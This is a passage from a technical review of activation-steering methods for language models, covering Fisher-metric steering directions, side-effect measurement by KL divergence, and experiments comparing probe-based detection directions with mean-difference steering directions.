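Real models are far more lopsided. Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank of G, which is roughly the number of directions that substantially affect the next token. In GPT-2 Small, the median was 18 out of 768 dimensions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between three and six out of 4,096, although for these two models the calculation kept only the 50 most influential directions. Most small changes to a middle activation therefore barely affect the next token.

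### Avoiding the full matrix

A program can find the Fisher-metric direction using only products of G with individual vectors. This avoids computing the whole Jacobian, which for an 8-billion-parameter model would take thousands of passes through the upper layers at every steering step. To multiply G by a vector v, Wang and colleagues move the activation a tiny distance forwards and backwards along v and run the upper layers each time. The difference between the two results gives Jv. They multiply this by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens, and a backward pass then multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

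A randomised algorithm uses 140 such products to estimate the 50 directions that affect the output most, and the program inverts the regularised metric within them. The program does this once per prompt and keeps the Jacobian fixed for all 30 steering steps, updating only q and the token probabilities. Wang and colleagues report that recomputing the Jacobian at each step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results. The experiment on Llama-3-8B took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases, or about 86 seconds per case, whereas applying a precomputed mean difference takes almost no compute.

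Picozzi also describes an exact method that includes the full vocabulary. It uses automatic differentiation to compute both products with J and conjugate gradients to solve for the direction. His full calculations fit on a single GPU for models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### Tests on verb forms

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran", using 50 or 100 passages of web text for each. They selected the passages by nearly the same rule as Park and colleagues, using a prepared list of verb forms. They steered with each method until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% and then 90% of the probability of the listed verbs.

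The direction they applied differs from G⁻¹q. That direction can be almost perpendicular to q, in which case reaching the target takes impractically large steps. FishBack therefore fixes the angle:

δ ∝ k·q̂ + √(1 − k²)·r̂

Here q̂ is q rescaled to length one, and r̂ is the part of the regularised Fisher-metric direction perpendicular to q, also rescaled to length one. They set the constant k, the cosine between δ and q, to 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter models and 0.3 for GPT-2 Small. In the larger models, the original direction had a median cosine of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, so fixing k at 0.5 typically turned it further from q than it should be according to the theory.

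To measure side effects, they remove the listed verb forms from the vocabulary, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compute the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering. The table gives the median ratio of each method's side effects to FishBack's at the same share of the new form. It covers all the GPT-2 layers they tested, but only the early and middle layers of the larger models.

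| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Probe directions (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Trained direction (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Fitted affine change (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Euclidean steering along q | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
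| Best of the first five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack had smaller side effects than the mean difference in about 70% of cases in each model. A case counts only if both methods reach the target, and some methods often failed to. ActAdd, for example, reached only 13% of the targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small. FishBack's advantage nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Wang and colleagues tested each combination of verb form and competing method separately. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, FishBack was significantly better in 15 of 17 combinations, but at layer 24 it was better in only one of 18.

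The Jacobian seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues used H without the Jacobian, the resulting direction in the larger models was nearly parallel to q at the early and middle layers, so it corrected very little. In Qwen3-8B, side effects were 1.4 to 3.6 times as large as with the pullback metric, although each layer had only 12 to 22 usable cases.

Their measure of side effects misses a lot. If steering changed "maintain" to "builds" instead of "maintains", the measure would not register the change of verb, as long as both verbs were on the list. It would also miss probability moving from the listed verbs to unrelated words if the unrelated words kept their relative proportions. Wang and colleagues argue that the measure captures most of the side effects when the listed verbs have little probability, and they say the listed verbs have little probability throughout their tests. But their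 selection rule requires the listed verbs to have at least 70% of the probability before steering.

The experiments also measure only the probabilities of one token, not generated text, so they don't show whether FishBack can make answers more truthful or less sycophantic.

### Do older methods assume a metric?

Wang and colleagues argue that CAA, ActAdd and ITI implicitly use a flat metric, which treats steps of equal length as equally large in every direction. If G were the identity matrix, the Fisher-metric direction would be q. However, CAA and ActAdd add a difference between activations, which generally isn't parallel to q. Wang and colleagues also concede that any direction that changes the concept can be written as the product of some metric and some scoring vector, so finding an implicit metric reveals little about a method.

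The cost of a direction is more informative. For a small effect of a given size, the KL divergence from steering along v, divided by the lowest possible KL divergence, is

(vᵀGv)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (q·v)²

This ratio is never below 1. In the toy model, v = (1, 1) gives 0.96 × 11.67 / 4 = 2.8, as before. The formula also shows why a crude direction can work well if it differs from the best direction only in ways that hardly affect the output. The ratio then stays close to 1, even if the cosine similarity between the two directions is low.

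The actual gain can be much smaller than the potential gain. For Euclidean steering, the ratio can be as high as (1 + κ)²/(4κ), where κ is the condition number of G. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, κ was about 12,000, which would allow a ratio of about 3,000. The measured side effects of Euclidean steering were typically only 1.8 times those of FishBack. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they show that a very uneven metric doesn't guarantee a large benefit. The benefit also depends on whether q mixes directions with very different side effects.

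### Predicting the effect of removing a feature

Picozzi tested the metric more directly at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, halfway through the model. He set one active sparse-autoencoder feature at a time to zero. Removing a feature changes the activation by a known vector Δ, so the metric predicts a KL divergence of ½ ΔᵀGΔ. Over 303 removals of 57 different features, the rank correlation between predicted and measured KL divergence was 0.997. Using the size of the feature's activation as the predictor instead gave a correlation of 0.896.

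Activation size predicts the change in output well because removing a larger vector usually changes the output more. The metric, G, also accounts for the vector's direction, which explains most of the remaining differences. This is strong evidence that G measures sensitivity correctly in the middle of a small model. It isn't evidence of control over a behaviour, because the test only covers how much the output changes, not whether the model becomes more honest or less sycophantic.

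Picozzi also used the metric to predict how selective each removal would be. He chose a set of target tokens in advance and measured what fraction of the total change in probabilities fell on them. The prediction divides the squared effect on the target by the cost:

(q·Δ)² / (ΔᵀGΔ)

The metric's correlation with the measured fraction was 0.935, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching, which uses the gradient to estimate the size of an effect. Picozzi notes that attribution patching remains better for predicting effect size.

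The two methods can rank features differently. Suppose removing feature A changes the target score by 0.1 and causes a KL divergence of 0.01, while removing feature B changes the score by 1 and causes a KL divergence of 2. The formula gives 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so A is more selective. Attribution patching would rank B higher because its effect is ten times as large. Finding which feature drives a behaviour requires the effect size, and avoiding side effects also requires the KL divergence.

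### Larger steps

Picozzi measured how much the metric's predictions worsen as steps grow. He used the metric to predict how many times more KL divergence Euclidean steering would cause than Fisher-metric steering with the same effect, then compared the predictions with 3,515 measurements across 11 models and three steering objectives. The median measured ratio was 0.967 times the prediction. Averaged over models, however, the measured ratio fell from 0.918 times the prediction for the smallest interventions to 0.755 for interventions ten times as large, which means the predicted ratio was about a third too high at the larger size.

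Even so, Euclidean steering caused on average about 12 times as much divergence as steering with the metric a quarter of the way through the models, and seven times as much at three quarters. These ratios are much larger than FishBack's, perhaps because Picozzi used smaller changes and a different measure of effect.

The direction may remain useful even when the cost estimate is unreliable. Wang and colleagues built a synthetic model in which they could compute the exact best direction. The Fisher-metric direction had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with it, even though the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance for which their theory guarantees an accurate cost. The direction may be less accurate in a real transformer, whose many layers can bend the path of a large change in ways that the synthetic model doesn't.

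One can also take many small steps and recompute G after each. Picozzi did this with both methods on 216 prompts, and the Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the Fisher-metric paths. These totals add up the divergence from each step to the next, which differs from the divergence between the original and final outputs.

### Effects after the next token

Changing a middle-layer activation at the end of the prompt also affects later tokens, because attention blocks at later positions read from the changed position. The pullback metric described so far measures only the effect on the next token, so a change that alters the tenth token but not the next one has zero length in this metric. The Fisher-metric direction could therefore have large side effects later in the answer.

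The wanted behaviour may not appear in the next token. A sycophantic reply and an honest one can both begin with "I think", so the first token's probability does little to distinguish them. Picozzi avoids this problem by computing q from the log-odds of whole continuations.

He tested this on four small models, with one objective for truthfulness and one against sycophancy. For each objective, he computed a steering vector from four prompts, using a Fisher metric averaged over four reference prompts to limit side effects. He then applied the vector unchanged to eight new prompts. The preferred continuations became more likely on average in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. The vectors changed the models' probabilities along the reference continuations three to six times less than Euclidean vectors with the same effect on the original four prompts.

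This suggests that a metric computed at the end of a prompt can also limit changes in the text that follows. But the reference continuations belonged to the same four prompts that Picozzi used to compute the metric, and they were fixed texts, so the model never had to continue from its own altered words. The effects were also small. The largest change he requested on the original prompts was 0.2 nats, which would raise the chance of choosing the preferred continuation over the rejected one from 50% to 55%. His test therefore shows a shift in preference between prepared texts, and a model could shift this way and still write a sycophantic reply.

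### Adding up the cost over an answer

Entesari and colleagues let the model write whole answers. They steer the last activation with a separate vector uₜ at each token position t, so they need no Jacobian. Changing a middle layer would require a Jacobian from the changed position to every later one.

The KL divergence between the steered and original distributions over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the steered model writes. Entesari and colleagues replace it with

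½ (u₁ᵀF₁u₁ + u₂ᵀF₂u₂ + … + u_TᵀF_Tu_T)

where T is the length of the answer and Fₜ is the average Fisher metric at position t. This involves two approximations. It replaces the exact divergence at each token with the quadratic formula for small changes, and it averages the metric over texts from the original model instead of the steered one.

The second approximation can fail even when every quadratic estimate is accurate. Suppose the original model begins its answer with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and steering at the second token has an effect of 0.01 nats after "yes" and 0.5 nats after "no". The average effect over the original model's answers is 0.059 nats. If steering at the first token raises the probability of "no" to 60%, the true average is 0.304 nats, about five times the estimate.

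The gradient of the approximate cost also leaves out how an early token affects later costs. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for answers of a fixed length, the total error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the steering strength, so the approximation is accurate when steering is weak enough. But part of their bound on the error grows with the square root of the vocabulary size and with the total length of earlier steering vectors, so it may be of little use for long answers.

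The method, MISVO, starts with all steering vectors at zero. It samples several answers, scores them with a reward function, and adjusts the vectors to make the tokens of the better answers more likely. A penalty discourages vectors with a high Fisher cost. MISVO repeats this process 16 or 32 times and returns the best answer. In total, it samples 256 answers per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones.

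They compared MISVO with best-of-N, which picks the best of the same number of unsteered answers, and AISP, which searches for steering vectors by sampling. The conversation task uses 500 prompts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The coding task uses 120 problems, scored by the percentage of tests passed. The table gives the average score of the best answer found. For code, the AISP result is from the better of two settings.

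| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Conversation, Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Conversation, Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Conversation, Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Code, LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Code, Gemma3-4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Code, Llama-3-8B | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

Entesari and colleagues count six of the seven results as the highest, but one of the six ties with best-of-N. In the conversation task, the same reward model guides the search and grades the result, so a higher score may partly reflect answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The scores also describe the best answer from a long search, which can be much better than the steered model's typical answer.

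They also measured how much steering changed the smallest model's token probabilities on 100 conversation prompts, by summing the KL divergence over answers written by the original model.

| Method | Reward | Total KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on the KL divergence itself | 8.49 | 120.1 |
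| Penalty on the squared length of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – |

MISVO achieved the highest reward with much less divergence than AISP or steering without a penalty. Its divergence of 47.5 nats is still large, even over an answer of up to 512 tokens, and the theory guarantees accuracy only for small changes. The measurement uses the original model's answers, so it misses changes that appear only in the steered model's answers.

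The comparison with the length penalty is inconclusive because the table includes only one penalty strength. That penalty kept the vectors about a seventh as long as MISVO's, which explains both the tiny divergence and the low reward. A weaker penalty would have allowed more steering and might have achieved a balance similar to MISVO's.

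## How can different directions be compared fairly?

Researchers usually compare two directions by computing their cosine similarity or by steering with both and seeing which changes the behaviour more. Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates used for the activations, and the steering result depends on the strength applied to each direction.

### Cosine and coordinates

Suppose two steering directions in a two-dimensional layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. An engineer triples the first coordinate of every activation and divides the weights that later layers apply to it by three. The model's outputs stay the same, but the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8.

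In general, if an invertible matrix A turns each activation h into Ah, a steering direction v becomes Av. A probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to keep the same scores, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. In the example, the steering direction (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), while a probe with the same entries becomes (1/3, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, but their dot product w·v is 2 before and after the change. The dot product is how much steering along v raises the probe's score, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates.

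Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, list which quantities each kind of transformation preserves. Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, but a stretch along one axis does not. Only rotations preserve the length of a steering vector. Picozzi compared models while stretching their activations at random without altering any outputs. The measured similarity of the models' activations fell steadily as he stretched them, while the similarity of their output distributions stayed constant.

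One could object that a trained model comes with one particular set of coordinates. Most transformers also normalise the length of the residual stream before each block reads it, so an exact stretch would require changing that step too. Yao and colleagues accept that a cosine is a fact about the model at hand, but they argue that researchers must reproduce it in other training runs before drawing a more general conclusion. Stretching the query and key vectors inside a basic attention head requires no redesign, because the head uses them only through their dot products, which stay the same if one multiplies the queries by A and the keys by A⁻ᵀ.

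### What counts as a low cosine?

Two directions can detect the same thing and still be almost perpendicular. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, built two detectors in Gemma-2-2B for questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One used a mean difference in activations, and the other subtracted the output vectors of words that open confident replies ("The") from those of words that open cautious ones ("Unfortunately"). Both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was only 0.11. The correlation between two detectors' scores on the same texts measures their agreement better than cosine similarity does, and it doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the activations.

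A cosine should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for this model's 2,304 dimensions. Galeone and colleagues found a cosine of 0.12 between their word-based detector and a refusal direction that they also built from word lists. They interpret this as a weak but real alignment because it is six times the chance level and the cosine stays between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models.

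However, the word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and demote "The", while "It" is on the promoted list of one and the demoted list of the other. If the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. A better baseline uses directions made in the same way as the ones under study, for example from random word lists with the same overlaps. For mean differences, one can shuffle the labels and recompute the direction many times.

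### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose replacing the ordinary dot product with one based on the model's vocabulary. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. For two contrasts between token vectors, c and c′, their version is

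⟨c, c′⟩ = cᵀC⁻¹c′

where C is the covariance of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. A change of coordinates alters c, c′ and C together, so the result stays the same.

The formula assumes that a causal inner product exists and that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French must not help predict whether it refers to a woman. These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension. Park, Choe and Veitch set all of these numbers to one and say that they have no principle for this choice.

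The matrix C is also the Fisher information metric at the last layer of a model that gives every token the same probability. The steering direction C⁻¹c is therefore the Fisher-metric direction for that uniform distribution. It is the same for every prompt, so it only has to be computed once, but it ignores which tokens are likely in a given context.

In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, while related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Multiplying by C⁻¹ evens out the spread of the token vectors, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Finding that separable concepts are perpendicular is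 therefore weak evidence for this inner product.

The method also needs pairs of words, which sycophancy and hallucination do not have. Park, Choe and Veitch leave middle layers to future work. A natural substitute in those layers is vᵀGv′, where v and v′ are two steering directions and G is the pullback metric averaged over many prompts. It measures how much small pushes along v and v′ change the output in the same way, regardless of the coordinates used.

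### Neurons and residual-stream directions in one space

A sparse probe has one weight per neuron and a discriminant has one per residual-stream dimension, so one cannot compare them entry by entry. The first solution is to map the neurons into the residual stream through their write vectors. Using the probe weights directly, as in the direction u from the first section, treats a rule for scoring neurons as an amount by which to change them. The average change in each neuron's activation is a better multiplier:

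u_S = Σ Δmⱼvⱼ, summed over the selected neurons

Here Δmⱼ is neuron j's mean activation with the behaviour minus its mean without it. The result is the selected neurons' contribution to the mean difference, and its signs are correct even if the probe used CETT.

In the toy block with write vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), probe weights of 2 and 1 gave u = (2, 1, 1). Suppose the first neuron's activation is 0.5 higher when the behaviour is present and the second's is 3 lower. Then u_S = (0.5, −3, 3.5), whose cosine with u is only 0.13. A third option, used in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), is to multiply a neuron's write vector by the largest activation observed for that neuron.

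Mapping through the write vectors leaves out what attention and earlier layers add to the residual stream. Like u, u_S does not reproduce the probe's scores.

The second solution is to compute the discriminant directly on the selected neurons' activations. This is easy with 35 neurons and 2,000 answers, because the covariance matrix normally has an inverse. The Fisher information metric can also be used here. If the columns of V are the selected neurons' write vectors, the metric for changes in their activations is VᵀGV.

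Fitting the discriminant on the sparse probe's 35 neurons keeps the inputs equal but removes most of the contrast between the methods. The discriminant can no longer use the rest of the residual stream, and it may point in nearly the same direction as the sparse probe once a researcher refits the probe without a penalty. The comparison therefore tests how to weight a given set of neurons, and a separate test is needed to show whether a sparse set is enough.

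### How hard to push

The simplest rule is to give every steering vector the same length. But activations differ greatly in size between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, they were about 10 units long in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so they set the size of each push as a fraction of the activation's length. Published steering strengths are also hard to compare. Yao and colleagues note that one common method rescales its vectors across behaviours and another does not, so a coefficient of 2 can produce pushes of very different sizes.

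**Equal movement between class means.** Bajwa and Poesio define a coefficient of 1 as the push that moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. Only the mean difference can do this exactly. For any other direction w, the push can only match the two averages in the score w·h, which gives

step = (w·Δμ / w·w) w

The length of this step is the length of the mean difference Δμ times the cosine between w and Δμ. For a discriminant with a cosine of 0.25, the step is a quarter as long as Δμ. The same rule shortened the steps along Bajwa and Poesio's logistic probes, which may partly explain why these probes steered weakly in several tests.

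**Equal KL divergence on neutral text.** Sadeghi and Becker instead choose the strength at which each direction causes the same side effect K, the average KL divergence between the original and steered next-token distributions on 200 sentences from Wikipedia. They measure K at six strengths and interpolate to a common budget, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats in their main tests. For a small push of strength a along w,

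K ≈ ½ a² wᵀḠw

where Ḡ is the Fisher information metric averaged over the neutral text. Because Sadeghi and Becker scale each push by the activation's length, their version weights each sentence's metric by that length squared. A budget of κ allows a strength of a = √(2κ / wᵀḠw). If q is the gradient of the wanted effect, the effect at that strength is about

a(q·w) = √(2κ) · (q·w) / √(wᵀḠw)

Comparing directions at equal KL divergence amounts to dividing each direction's effect by its length in the averaged Fisher metric, because the factor √(2κ) is the same for every direction.

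The three rules can rank the same directions differently. In the earlier example, the mean difference is (2, 1), the discriminant is (0.5, 4) and the metric has 0.25 and 4 on its diagonal. If the wanted effect depends equally on both coordinates, so that q = (1, 1), the Fisher-metric direction is (4, 0.25). The table gives each direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference.

| Rule | Mean difference | Discriminant | Fisher-metric direction |
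|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Equal movement between class means | 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Equal KL divergence | 1 | 0.42 | 1.54 |

The Fisher-metric direction ranks last under the first rule and first under the third. For small steps it must rank first under the third, because that rule orders directions by the ratio that the Fisher-metric direction maximises. Equal KL divergence is a reasonable way to compare a discriminant with a mean difference, but a test that includes the Fisher-metric direction also needs another measure of side effects.

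A budget on neutral text can also miss damage on other text. Sadeghi and Becker point out that equal K does not guarantee equal disruption on the task. The problem could be severe for neuron scaling. If the selected neurons are active only when the model states a fact, scaling them will hardly change neutral text, so the budget will allow a factor large enough to ruin factual answers. The neutral text should therefore include material on which the neurons are active but the behaviour is absent.

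### Controls

Random directions show how much an arbitrary push of the same size would change the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues compared a direction for output format with 100 random directions of the same length and ten contrasts between irrelevant tokens, and none of these 110 controls had an effect. But most directions in a middle layer barely influence the next token, so a random vector of equal length is often a weak baseline. Sadeghi and Becker make the test harder by giving their random directions the same K. For neurons, the equivalent is to compare with many random sets from the same layers, ideally with writes of similar size.

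Researchers can test the whole procedure by shuffling the labels at random and repeating every step, including the choice of layer and neurons. Any remaining success comes from the search rather than the behaviour.

The final test needs data that was not used for any earlier choice. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best steering direction on one held-out set and measured its advantage on another. They required a gain of at least 10% over the mean difference and a confidence interval that excluded zero. Related examples, such as different answers to the same question, must also stay in the same split, because training on one can reveal something about the others.

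A fair comparison of probing and steering also needs to use the same text for both. In Sadeghi and Becker's main sentiment test, the probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When they matched the texts, an apparent advantage of intermediate directions over the mean difference shrank or disappeared.

### Judging a transcript and writing one

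The result also depends on what one measures after steering. Bajwa and Poesio used two measures. In the first, the model reads a finished transcript and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the assistant was deceptive. They steer only the transcript's tokens and record how much the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" shifts. They scale this shift so that 1 equals the normal gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. In the second, the model writes a reply under steering, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates the reply from 1 to 10.

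On real conversations, a strong push along the mean difference for high stakes shifted the model's judgement by 1.34, which is more than the full gap. The rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy on arithmetic questions, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The push that gave the replies a very high rating, but also damaged their coherence, shifted the judgement by −0.92, away from sycophancy.

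These outcomes can differ because recognising a behaviour in someone else's text and producing it are different tasks, and a direction may affect only one of them. Damaged text can also distort the rating. A developer who wants to change what a model writes has to measure the text it generates. Sadeghi and Becker use shifts in the probabilities of prepared answers, a measure that falls between recognition and production because the margin between answers can move without changing the answer the model gives.

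### A direct test of sparse probes and Fisher directions

No study found so far tests an L1 neuron probe and either kind of Fisher direction on the same behaviour. The closest is *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another model to answer in one of 32 languages. Its score combines the share of replies in the right language with their relevance to the question. In Llama, steering with the mean difference scored 84.5 on average, compared with 80.1 for selected neurons, 48.6 for a linear probe and 23.6 for Fisher's discriminant. However, the neurons were chosen by how unevenly they activate across languages, not by an L1 probe. Each method also ran at its own best settings, not at settings with equal side effects, so the scores do not show which direction achieves more for the same disturbance.

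Unnecessary tool calls would suit a direct test, because a program can check them without a judge. Llama-3.1-8B calls irrelevant tools often enough to leave room for the rate to rise or fall. If every prompt offers an irrelevant tool, a probe cannot succeed just by detecting whether a tool is present. The researcher would record activations at the last token of the prompt, fit every direction at the same layer, and divide the prompts into sets for fitting, choosing settings and testing. Each comparison in the table isolates one part of the methods.

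| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| L1-selected neurons and random neurons from the same layer | whether the selection matters |
| L1 weights and a discriminant on the same neurons | whether the weighting matters for detection |
| The selected neurons' average write (u_S) and the full mean difference | what leaving out the rest of the stream costs |
| Regularised discriminant and mean difference | whether the correction for variance matters |
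| Fisher-metric direction and Euclidean steering along the same gradient | whether the correction for output sensitivity matters |

Both methods in the last row would use the gradient of the log-odds that the reply opens with a tool call. This gives them direct information about the outcome, which the label-based methods lack, so crediting the metric with their whole advantage over the mean difference would be misleading.

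To compare directions fairly, a researcher would test every steering method at the same set of KL budgets on neutral text. These budgets favour the Fisher-metric direction, so the researcher would also measure how often the model still makes correct calls when it needs a tool, and how well it answers ordinary questions. Existing tests are too small to detect small differences between methods. A study needs about 700 test prompts per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate of unnecessary calls from a 15% rate, though it usually needs fewer if every method runs on the same prompts.

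## Does the direction that detects a behaviour best also change it best?

The direction that detects a behaviour best is usually not the one that changes it best. Bajwa and Poesio trace this finding to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which steered a model towards truthful answers by changing the outputs of selected attention heads. The paper used a logistic probe on each head to choose which heads to change, but pushing their outputs along the difference between class means worked clearly better than pushing along the probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern in the residual stream. The difference between class means had the strongest effect on whether a model treated a statement as true, although in the smallest Llama 2 model it classified statements less accurately than logistic regression did.

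*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, provides another example. According to Sadeghi and Becker's summary, a trained probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but differ as interventions. These comparisons used fixed directions at a chosen strength, so they could not show whether a direction between the two would work better, or whether the more effective direction did better only because it disturbed the model more.

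### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems with the regularised family introduced earlier, w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within each class, and a large λ gives the mean difference. They tested the mean difference itself and 13 values of λ, measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance. They adjusted the size of the push along each direction so that every direction caused the same KL divergence on neutral sentences.

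The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer 44% of the way through the model. For truthfulness, they computed the directions from answers to half the questions in TruthfulQA and tested them on the other half. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, again split in half, and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

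The table gives the range of λ values that were indistinguishable from the best on this data, first for detection and then for steering. The last two columns give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The figure after each slash comes from a control in which the probe and the steering prompt used matching texts. For the last column, the researchers chose the best λ on half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

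| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
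| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

In all six rows, the direction that steers best is closer to the mean difference than the direction that detects best. The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored between 0.60 and 0.89. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no intermediate direction beat the mean difference by the 10% that the researchers had required in advance.

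Gemma's mean difference barely detects truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.596, yet steering along it moved the answer margin by 0.56 nats. The same test moved Llama's margin by 0.33 nats. Both effects are modest. A shift of 0.33 nats multiplies the odds of the true answer over the best false one by about 1.4, which often leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged.

For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. But much of this gain depended on the mismatch described earlier between the long reviews that the probe read and the short steering prompts. When the researchers computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

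Part of the original gain seems to have come from computing the mean difference at a poorly chosen position. In Llama, the mean difference computed at the steered position moved the log-odds by 1.04 with a side effect of 0.0008 nats, while the one computed from full reviews moved them by 0.85 with twice the side effect. But the control also shortened the training texts, so it does not isolate the effect of position.

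Matching the texts raised Gemma's truthfulness ratio to 1.87, mainly because the mean difference had a weaker effect rather than because an intermediate direction had a stronger one. The mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. In that one case, even the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference.

The gap between the detection and steering peaks is more robust than the exact location of the steering peak. At budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond in every case. The researchers also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it. In the four cases where rotation reached the same side effect, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. The rotation affected some texts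 more strongly than others, so it provides little evidence about whether intermediate directions steer better than the mean difference.

### Layers where a concept is easy to read but hard to change

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering range lay further towards the mean difference than the best detection range, though in four of these the ranges overlapped. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where steering along the mean difference did not make the model more truthful.

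The sweep's results also differed between layers. The table shows the best detector's AUROC and the mean difference's steering effect at five of Llama's 32 layers.

| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
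| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness is still easy to detect at layer 28, but steering there has almost no effect on it, even though it causes nearly five times as much KL divergence on neutral text as steering at layer 14. By layer 28, the model's answer may already be determined, and the remaining layers may make little use of the truth signal. Sentiment probably stays steerable because the test only requires a positive or negative word as the next token, which a late layer can still produce.

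Whether an intermediate direction beats the mean difference also depends on the layer. For sentiment, it did better at every layer where the mean difference worked at all. For truthfulness, it did better at some layers, but at several of these the mean difference had so little effect that the ratio isn't very informative.

### Why a good detector can push weakly

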